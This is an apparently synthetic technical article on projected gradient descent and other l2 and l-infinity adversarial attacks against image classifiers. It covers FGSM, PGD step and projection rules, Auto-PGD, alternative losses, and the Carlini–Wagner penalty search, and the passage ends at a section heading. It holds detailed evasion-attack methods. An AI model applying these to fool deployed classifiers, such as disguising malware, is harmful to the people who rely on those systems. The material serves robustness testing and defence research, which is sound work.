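# Projected gradient descent and other l2 and l-infinity attacks in adversarial and certified training

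## What is an adversarial example, and what counts as robust?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. The best-studied cases are images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a confident wrong one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard algorithm for finding such changes. Researchers use it and related attacks to test finished models, and also during training, so that the model learns from inputs that currently fool it. Certified training, which aims to produce networks that a computer can prove are resistant to such changes, also uses these attacks.

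NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes adversarial examples as "evasion" attacks, in which the attacker changes the model's input but not the trained model. A malware author, for example, may want a malicious program to pass as harmless. Adversarial examples also matter when there is no attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a system that fails one time in a billion looks flawless under random testing, since a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure. A deliberate search for the worst case may find one.

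### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, x, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three for a colour image. Each number ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A classifier is a function with adjustable weights, θ, that takes x and produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The class with the highest logit is the model's answer. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the other logits, so it is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong.

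Training needs a smoother measure of error than right or wrong, and that measure is the loss. Most classifiers use cross-entropy. For correct class y and logits z, it is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), summing over every wrong class i.

With two classes, a margin of 2 gives a loss of about 0.13 and a margin of −1 gives about 1.31. With ten classes, the margin no longer determines the loss exactly. A wrong answer has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, and a right answer has a loss below log 10, or 2.30, so a loss between those values can come from either. An attack can therefore raise the loss substantially without causing an error.

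Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Extending the same calculation back to the input gives the input gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. A gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the pixels so that the loss increases.

### Norms, budgets and pixel limits

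*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a perturbation δ of an input x as successful if δ belongs to a set of allowed perturbations and the model's top class at x + δ differs from the true label y. The set should be small enough that y remains the true label for every x + δ. Otherwise, erasing a 3 and drawing an 8 would count as a successful attack on a digit classifier that correctly answers 8.

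The usual way to keep changes small is to limit a norm, a measure of the perturbation's size. Two norms dominate this literature:

- The l2 norm is Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of coordinates.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation norm allowed, and the ε-ball is the set of all inputs within that distance of x. The l-infinity ball is a box, since each coordinate may change by up to ε regardless of the others. In l2 the coordinates share the budget, because their squared changes can sum to at most ε². Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that turning a single greyscale pixel from black to white gives a perturbation of norm 1.0 in either norm. Doing the same to a second pixel leaves the l-infinity norm at 1.0 but raises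 the l2 norm to about 1.41.

The altered image must also be valid, so every coordinate of x + δ has to stay between 0 and 1. This pixel-range constraint, often called the box constraint, excludes part of the ε-ball for any image with very dark or very bright areas, because a black pixel, for example, can only get brighter.

The usual budget depends on the dataset. For MNIST, a collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, the common l-infinity budget is 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range. The digits can survive such a large change because the images are almost pure black and white. A stroke at 1.0 stays at or above 0.7 and the background stays at or below 0.3, so a cut at 0.5 would recover the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the problem stops making sense beyond 0.5, because the attacker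 could then turn every image a uniform grey.

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and its budgets are much tighter. Image files typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write l-infinity budgets as fractions of 255. The usual limit is 8/255, and work on provable robustness often uses 2/255 as well. The customary l2 budget is 0.5, which is a separate convention and not a conversion of the l-infinity limit. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 coordinates, an l2 budget of 0.5 moves each by only about 2.3/255, while moving every coordinate by 8/255 produces an l2 norm of about 1.74.

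Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes matter using only a linear model, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n coordinates and the weights have average absolute value m, an attacker who moves every coordinate by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the total by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n, while the l-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε. With 3,072 coordinates, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 0.96. If each coordinate moved up or down at random by the same amount, the changes would mostly cancel and typically shift the total by less than 0.02.

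Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction should raise the loss, according to the input gradient. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, it made one ordinary network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images. Such worst-case changes are very different from random noise of the same norm. Training on noise barely helped, leaving an error rate of 86.2%, while training on FGSM's own examples lowered it to 17.9%.

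### Threat models

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. A norm and a budget give only part of this. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has little or no inside information and may only be able to submit inputs and read outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

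Carlini and colleagues defend assuming white-box access with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box attacker with the same budget, but the reverse does not hold. Whether white-box access is realistic hardly matters during training, since whoever trains the network already has its weights.

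The threat model also determines what would refute a robustness claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand l2 perturbations up to 1.5, an l-infinity attack does not refute that by finding an example with a larger l2 perturbation, though the example may be useful to know about. A claim that survives every test still covers only the perturbations in its threat model. Real attackers can also rotate an image or change its colours, and no small norm ball covers those changes. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but still recommend working on them, arguing that a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. That judgement is unproven but reasonable, and it makes norm-bounded tests better at exposing weakness than at establishing safety.

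### Two ways to pose the attack

An attacker can fix a perturbation budget and search for the highest loss within it, or search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack software, sorts gradient-based attacks into these two types, called fixed-budget and minimum-norm. PGD and FGSM are fixed-budget attacks.

The two problems are closely related. If we knew the exact distance from each test image to the nearest error, the model's robust accuracy at ε would be the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. Plotted against ε, robust accuracy starts at the accuracy on unaltered images and falls as ε grows. A minimum-norm attack estimates this whole curve in one run, while a fixed-budget attack estimates it at a single ε, which is all that training with a fixed ε requires.

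### From the discovery to the min-max objective

Research on fooling classifiers is older than modern deep learning. The current line of work dates from 2013, and Carlini and Wagner credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing adversarial examples in image classification. Szegedy's group used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for the smallest perturbation in l2 norm that changed the classifier's prediction. This worked reliably but was too slow to repeat throughout training. A year later, FGSM needed only one gradient, which made adversarial examples quick enough to generate during training. Others soon refined FGSM by taking several smaller steps.

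Researchers also proposed defences, many of which later failed. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried, which showed that the distilled networks had been less robust than the 0.5% success rate implied.

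Mądry and colleagues responded in 2017 by stating the goal before choosing any attack. They asked for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Problems of this shape go back decades in the field of robust optimisation. The order of the two operations matters, as the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains: the maximum sits inside the minimum, so the attacker moves second and can tailor δ to whatever weights the trainer has picked. If the weights brought this worst-case loss close to zero, no allowed perturbation could cause more than a rare error. Using PGD to approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network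 that classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under their strongest PGD attack at 8/255.

### What attacks and proofs can establish

The word "approximate" carries a lot of weight there. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general, and Croce and colleagues note that this holds even for single-layer networks. What remains is to trap the true value between two quantities that a computer can calculate:

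loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ upper bound computed by a verifier.

The left half holds because the attack's perturbation is one of the allowed ones, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. The verifier on the right is a program that analyzes the entire ε-ball at once. It typically computes a region certain to contain every output the network could produce from inputs in the ball, then uses the highest loss in that region as its bound. The region is usually larger than necessary, so the bound is usually above the true maximum, but it is never below it.

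In an invented example with ten classes, the true worst-case loss for an image is 0.6, which is below 0.69, so no allowed perturbation changes the answer. An attack finds a loss of 0.4, and a verifier returns an upper bound of 1.5. Neither result proves that the image is safe, because the attack might have missed a perturbation with a higher loss, and a loss of 1.5 is compatible with an error.

In practice verifiers usually work with the margin, where the signs flip: if the smallest possible margin is above zero, the image is safe. Each test image then lands in one of three groups. For some, the attack has produced an error, and they are definitely not robust. For others, the verifier has proved that the answer is correct across the whole ball. The rest are undecided. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, and certified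 accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved this. It follows that

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Accuracy on unaltered images is higher still, or at best equal, since "no change" is among the allowed perturbations.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports results for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at an l-infinity budget of 2/255. The network produced by certified training kept 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and a verifier certified 65.08%, so its robust accuracy is known to within about three and a half percentage points. The other network was produced by adversarial training, which minimises the left-hand side of the inequality. It scored higher under AutoAttack,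 at 72.41%, but its certified accuracy was roughly zero, an estimate based on a small trial in which the verifier failed to settle any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Its robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from near zero to 72.41%. It is probably towards the top of that range, because certificates often fall far short for networks that were not trained to be certified, but these measurements cannot show which of the two networks is more robust.

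## How does projected gradient descent find adversarial examples?

PGD takes repeated gradient steps to increase the loss while staying within the ε-ball around the original image. It starts at the original image or at a random point nearby. Each step computes the input gradient at the current point and moves a fixed distance in the direction that should raise the loss fastest. If the step leaves the ball, PGD moves to the nearest point in the ball. The method is called "descent" because optimisation problems are usually framed as minimisation, and Mądry and colleagues describe PGD as descent on the negative of the loss.

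The choice of norm affects both the direction of each step and the way back into the ball.

### The best step of a given length

Close to the current point, the loss is roughly linear. If g is the input gradient there, a small move s changes the loss by about

g·s = g₁s₁ + … + g_d s_d.

The best step s maximizes this sum while keeping the norm of s within a step size α. *Mind the box* (2021) states the PGD step in this form for both norms, and Chan (2020), in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, derives the solution for each norm when the classifier is linear.

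In l-infinity, each coordinate should move the full α in the direction its gradient points:

s = α·sign(g), which raises the linearised loss by α(|g₁| + … + |g_d|).

Here sign(g) replaces every positive entry of g by +1 and every negative entry by −1. In l2, where the coordinates share a budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·s ≤ ‖g‖₂‖s‖₂, with equality only when s points the same way as g, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to length α:

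s = α·g/‖g‖₂, which raises the linearised loss by α‖g‖₂.

An l-infinity step changes a pixel that barely affects the loss as much as the pixel that affects it most, while an l2 step changes pixels with larger gradients more.

Both formulas discard the gradient's overall size, which keeps the steps from becoming tiny when the model is confident. With two classes and a linear model, the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is the margin. At a margin of 10 it is about 5,900 times smaller than at a margin of 1, so an attack with steps proportional to the raw gradient would barely change a confidently classified image. Mądry and colleagues give a more practical reason: fixing the gradient's length makes the step size easier to choose.

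FGSM is the one-step l-infinity case, with α = ε:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(g).

The l2 counterpart is x + ε·g/‖g‖₂. Either step ends exactly on the boundary of the ball, so no projection is needed. For linear models, this single step is already the best possible attack, as Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. In a neural network, the gradient changes along the way, and a direction that was right at x may be wrong halfway to the boundary. For this reason, MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, discourage using FGSM for either attack or defence. Mądry and colleagues had an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 32.7%, and PGD reduced it to 3.5%.

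### Getting back inside the ball

After a step, the perturbation may exceed the budget. The projection replaces it with the nearest perturbation that does not, measured by Euclidean distance. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) lists the closed forms:

- In l-infinity, cut each coordinate off at −ε and ε, leaving those already within the limits alone.
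- In l2, replace δ by ε·δ/max(ε, ‖δ‖₂). This shrinks a perturbation that is too long to length ε, keeping its direction, and leaves a shorter one unchanged.

Writing P for the projection and g for the gradient at x + δ, the two PGD updates are

l-infinity: δ ← P(δ + α·sign(g))

l2: δ ← P(δ + α·g/‖g‖₂).

The gradient has to be recomputed at every step, which costs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

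An implementation also clips x + δ to the valid pixel range. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training* (2024) gives a single formula for the usual order, which is to take a step, project onto the ball, and then clip. The clipped image stays within the ball because the original pixels were valid, so clipping only moves altered pixels closer to their original values.

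The order of projection and clipping makes no difference for l-infinity, since both operations just limit each pixel to an interval, but it can for l2. Suppose a pixel is already at full brightness and the gradient step would brighten it further. If the projection comes first, the change to that pixel uses part of the l2 budget shared by all pixels, and clipping then removes the change. The resulting perturbation is still allowed, but it is shorter than it could have been. Later steps recover much of the lost length.

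### A classifier with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (1, 0.5), and a linear classifier gives the correct class a margin of 3x₁ − 4x₂. The margin is 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, so the classifier labels the image correctly. An attacker can lower the margin by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second.

Let the budget be ε = 0.15. The best l-infinity perturbation is (−0.15, +0.15). It lowers the margin by 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, to −0.05, so the classifier makes an error. In l2, the best direction is the negated weight vector divided by its length of 5, which is (−0.6, +0.8). The best perturbation is therefore (−0.09, +0.12). It lowers the margin by only 0.75, to 0.25, so the classifier is still correct.

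PGD with a step size of 0.1 gets to the same two places in two steps:

| | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | (−0.10, +0.10), margin 0.30 | (−0.06, +0.08), margin 0.50 |
| Step 2, before projection | (−0.20, +0.20) | (−0.12, +0.16), length 0.20 |
| Step 2, after projection | (−0.15, +0.15), margin −0.05 | (−0.09, +0.12), margin 0.25 |

The l-infinity projection cuts both coordinates back from 0.20 to 0.15. The l2 projection multiplies both by 0.75.

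The same arithmetic gives the smallest budget at which an attack can succeed. In l-infinity, each unit of budget lowers the margin by |3| + |−4| = 7, so the margin reaches zero at ε = 1/7, or about 0.143, and any larger budget allows an error. In l2, each unit lowers the margin by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. The budget of 0.15 lies between the two thresholds, which is why the l-infinity attack succeeded and the l2 attack failed.

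The 7 and the 5 are dual norms of the weights w = (3, −4). Ribeiro and colleagues define the dual of a norm as the largest value w·s can take when s has norm at most 1, which is the linearised problem from above with α = 1. The dual of l-infinity is the l1 norm, the sum of absolute values, and l2 is its own dual. For any two-class linear classifier,

worst margin within budget ε = margin − ε × (dual norm of w),

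smallest perturbation that removes the margin = margin / (dual norm of w),

as long as the pixel limits do not get in the way. Chan (2020), in *Min-Distance Attacks*, proves the second formula for both norms. The shift of ε·m·n in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues is the same thing, because n weights of average absolute size m have an l1 norm of m·n.

On a linear model, a failed attack therefore also proves that no perturbation of the same length can succeed. Here the attack found the exact minimum of the margin, 0.25, so no l2 perturbation of length 0.15 can fool this classifier. A failed attack on a neural network does not prove this. Replacing w in the formula with the margin's gradient gives only an estimate of the distance to an error, and the true distance may be longer or shorter.

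### Step size, random starts and restarts

A step that is too small may never reach the best part of the ball, and one that is too large keeps jumping over it. In tests with 100 steps, Mądry and colleagues set

α = 2.5ε/100,

or, for any number of steps, 2.5ε divided by that number. The ball is 2ε wide, so steps that add up to 2.5ε can take the attack from any starting point to any part of the boundary, with a little left over for moving along it. At a budget of 8/255, 20 steps would each have size 1/255.

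Many published attacks do not follow this rule. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of clothing images, used 20 steps of ε/4, twice the total distance under the rule, and found that the loss had levelled off before the last step.

| Attack | Budget ε | Steps × step size | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST training, l-infinity | 0.3 | 40 × 0.01 | 1.3ε |
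| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training, l-infinity | 8/255 | 7 × 2/255 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 hardest test, l-infinity | 8/255 | 20 × 2/255 | 5ε |
| *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, CIFAR-10 training, l2 | 0.5 | 50 × 0.05 | 5ε |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST test, l-infinity | 0.1 and 0.2 | 20 × ε/4 | 5ε |

The first two rows fall short of 2ε. On MNIST this probably matters little, because most pixels are at or near 0 or 1 and can only move one way, which halves the distance they might need to cover. On CIFAR-10 the shortfall is small. A pixel whose perturbation starts at −8/255 and should end at +8/255 will stop at +6/255.

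PGD usually starts at a random point, so a pixel's perturbation can start at −8/255. For l-infinity, the attack draws each coordinate of δ uniformly between −ε and ε, then clips the image to valid pixel values. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks within the ball, and which one PGD climbs depends on where it starts. An attacker can therefore run PGD several times from different starting points and count the attack as successful if any run fools the network. Durgule, for example, made three such runs per image when measuring robust accuracy.

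Mądry and colleagues measured what restarts add on an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3:

| | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The same network was 95.6% accurate under FGSM. Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 takes 2.5 times as much computation and lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while increasing the number of runs from one to 20 takes 20 times as much and lowers it by 2.8. Longer runs were the more efficient use of computation here, although neither method fully substitutes for the other.

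These gains are compatible with another of their findings. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But when an image is already close to being misclassified, a slightly higher loss is enough to change the prediction, so restarts can find new errors even when the final losses are all similar.

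The number of steps matters more when the network has no defence. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, attacked an undefended face-recognition network at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 13.62% under seven steps of PGD and 1.70% under 20.

### Why PGD can walk in circles

A fixed step size can keep the attack from converging even on very easy problems. Suppose the loss has a single peak at 0 along one coordinate, the attack is at 0.03, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient points down towards 0, so the attack moves to −0.07. There the gradient points up, so the attack moves back to 0.03, and it alternates between these two points forever. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes the general problem. Taking the sign of the gradient amounts to using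 a different step size for each coordinate, set by the current gradient alone, and such a method can fail to converge even on convex problems, which are among the easiest to optimise.

On images, the circling happens mostly on the boundary of the ball. Suppose ε = 0.1, α = 0.025, and the loss is highest at the boundary point δ = (0.1, 0.03). The first coordinate reaches 0.1 and stays there, because each step pushes it out and each projection brings it back. The second moves in multiples of 0.025, so it never lands on 0.03 and alternates between 0.025 and 0.05.

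In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) save computation by stopping PGD once it starts to cycle. Plain PGD has no memory and no randomness after the start, so each perturbation depends only on the previous one. If the attack returns to an earlier perturbation, it will therefore repeat the same sequence indefinitely. None of the perturbations in that sequence fooled the model the first time, so the attack can stop there without changing the result.

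The algorithm starts from δ = 0. After every step, it stops and reports success if the model's answer is now wrong, or failure if the perturbation has occurred before, which means the attack is in a cycle. Otherwise it records the perturbation and continues, up to a limit of 1,000 steps. To save memory, it stores only a hash (a short fingerprint) of each perturbation's dot product with a fixed random vector. Two different perturbations could in principle share a hash and end an attack too early, but in the experiments, robust accuracy with and without cycle detection agreed to two decimal places on all 12 models.

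The models were publicly available robust classifiers, and the step size was ε/4. The savings varied widely:

- On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, cycle detection cut the number of steps by 90% to 92% for four of five models and by 42% for the other. One model needed 2.7 million steps instead of 29.1 million.
- On CIFAR-10, it saved 95% and 96% for two models and 46% for a third.
- On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, it saved about 96% for two models and less than 2% for two others.

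Running time mostly fell by similar amounts, but the extra checks made the attack up to 2% slower on the two CIFAR-100 models with almost no savings. For those two models, PGD showed no cycle within 1,000 steps on at least half of the images where it failed to fool the model. Doldo and colleagues do not establish why cycles appear so much later for some networks than for others.

All of these savings come from images on which PGD fails to fool the model, since the version used for comparison already stopped at the first error. Stopping there also saves steps, because successful attacks typically needed only three. Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD implementations in three popular toolkits (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) run every step even after the attack has succeeded.

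Doldo and colleagues suggest that cycle detection could also speed up adversarial training. The gain would probably be small, because the median unfooled image took at least 33 steps to reach a cycle on every model tested, and training attacks are often much shorter, like the seven-step attack in the table above. The experiments also cover only l-infinity attacks. An l2 step can point in any direction, so an l2 attack may circle a peak without returning to exactly the same point.

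An attacker can use the saved steps to restart from a new random point whenever a cycle appears. With 500 steps per image on the seven CIFAR models, restarting lowered measured robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points compared with stopping at the first cycle, and on some models it took more than ten times as many steps. A detected cycle shows that one run of PGD will never succeed, but an adversarial example may still exist. On CIFAR-100, Doldo and colleagues measured robust accuracies with PGD that differed by as much as 7% from those measured with AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size.

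## What other attacks do the toolkits offer?

A PGD user must choose a step size, a loss to maximize and a budget ε. A bad step size or loss can make a network look more robust than it is, and a single budget gives one point on the curve of robust accuracy against ε. Many of the other attacks in toolkits such as Foolbox remove one of these choices. Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically, alternative losses replace cross-entropy where its gradient isn't useful, and minimum-norm attacks adjust the budget as they run.

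### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed Auto-PGD so that the user chooses only the number of steps. The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the l-infinity ball, and the attack reduces it when progress stalls. Each iteration takes an ordinary PGD step from the current point x_k to a point z, then combines that step with the previous move:

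x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1})),

where P returns the result to the ball and the valid pixel range. The last term is momentum. If a new step would exactly undo the previous one, momentum cuts it in half, which steadies the attack while its steps are still large.

At certain checkpoints, Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the checks become more frequent as the run goes on. The attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

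- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

These rules break the cycles that trap ordinary PGD. In the earlier example, the loss peaked at 0 and an attack with step size 0.1 alternated forever between 0.03 and −0.07. Only half of those steps raise the loss, so at the next checkpoint Auto-PGD would halve the step size to 0.05 and return to 0.03, the better of the two points. Ignoring momentum, its next step would reach −0.02, and after another halving it would move from there to 0.005.

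The checkpoints scale with the length of the run. With 1,000 steps, the first is at step 220, so the attack can explore the ball with large steps for much longer. On adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Croce and Hein found that longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher loss by the end. Ordinary PGD levelled off at a lower loss with each of the seven step sizes they tried.

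### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

A better step size is no help if the gradient is zero. Let p_i be the probability that softmax assigns to class i. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summing over every wrong class i.

When the network is very confident in the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the coefficients are tiny. PGD's normalised steps can handle a tiny gradient, but the smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. With two classes and a margin of 110, the coefficients are about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, so the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient's sign is then also zero, so the attack doesn't change the input.

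Large logits can make an attack fail without making the network more robust. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves their order unchanged, so the network classifies every input as before and has the same adversarial examples. Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of l-infinity PGD on the cross-entropy loss at ε = 0.031, first on the original network and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original network, almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make PGD work, and the measured robust accuracy was much lower. In a separate test, the network's accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits reduced the accuracy to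 41.16%.

The same effect explains much of the apparent success of defensive distillation, which divides the logits by a constant, often 100, during training but not afterwards. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. Dividing the logits by the constant again made the older L-BFGS attack work. FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

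### Losses that survive rescaling

One alternative is the margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients and contains no probabilities that could shrink it towards zero. Multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the loss and its gradient by the same constant. PGD normalises its steps, so they stay the same unless the numbers become too large or too small for the computer to store. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could therefore mask the gradient in principle.

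Their own alternative, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

Rescaling multiplies the top and bottom by the same constant, which cancels. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither. For an invented network with three classes, where the correct class has the first logit, the losses are:

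| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 (all × 10) | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 (all × 100) | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.5 |
| 15, 13, 11 (all + 10) | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |

A targeted version of DLR pushes the input towards a chosen wrong class t. It replaces the numerator with z_y − z_t and uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator, instead of the third-largest alone. With the third-largest alone, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the correct class had the largest logit and t had the third-largest.

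To separate the effect of the loss from that of the step size, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks built to resist l-infinity attacks. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows the number of networks on which Auto-PGD beat the best of the six versions. It also shows the average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and under the PGD version that was most often successful.

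| Loss | Networks on which Auto-PGD beat all six | Average accuracy, PGD with momentum and step ε/4 | Average accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

This comparison is demanding for Auto-PGD, because on each network it is measured against the best of six attacks, chosen with hindsight. Even so, the adaptive step size gains only one or two percentage points on average. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowers PGD's average by more than four points, so the choice of loss mattered more on these networks. Some of that difference probably comes from networks like the one by Atzmon and colleagues, on which cross-entropy fails almost completely.

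The margin and DLR losses have similar averages, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. The choice of loss made little difference among networks trained for l2 robustness.

Auto-PGD lost mainly on networks where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that following its gradient doesn't help. Large jumps would then work better, acting as a kind of informed random search.

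### Carlini and Wagner's penalty search

A minimum-norm attack has to make the perturbation small and also make the network err. The second requirement is awkward because, unlike the ε-ball, the set of misclassified inputs has no simple projection. Carlini and Wagner turned it into a penalty. For an untargeted l2 attack, they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin at x + δ, 0).

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second lowers the margin until it reaches zero. The original version is targeted and replaces the margin with the highest non-target logit minus the target logit.

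Choosing c is difficult. In the earlier example with two pixels, the margin was 1, its gradient had length 5, and the smallest l2 perturbation that removed the margin had length 0.2. After moving a distance t in the best direction, the objective is t² + c(1 − 5t), which is lowest at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack stops at 0.1, halfway to the boundary. To reach the boundary, c must be at least 0.08. For any linear classifier the threshold is 2 × margin / (gradient length)², so with the same margin, a gradient ten times smaller requires a c a hundred times larger.

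On neural networks, a c that is too large also makes the attack less effective, because the early steps favor misclassification with little regard for distance and the attack ends with a larger perturbation than necessary. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search over c for each image. When comparing versions of their attack, they used 20 values of c, with 10,000 steps for each.

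That comparison covered seven penalty terms. Cross-entropy produced the longest perturbations, about three times as long as those from the best term. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image but 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the attack moving was about a million times too large by the end. Penalties based on the logits worked better because the logits changed almost linearly between the two images.

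The attack also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping, by writing the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w. Clipping after each step can disrupt optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, such as Adam, which Carlini and Wagner used.

Their l-infinity version needs a different distance term because only the largest change contributes to the l-infinity norm. Reducing that change can let another coordinate's change grow, and the attack then alternates between the two. The new term instead penalises every coordinate whose change exceeds a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the attack gets all the changes below it. The search ends when the attack can no longer do this.

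### DDN: separating direction from length

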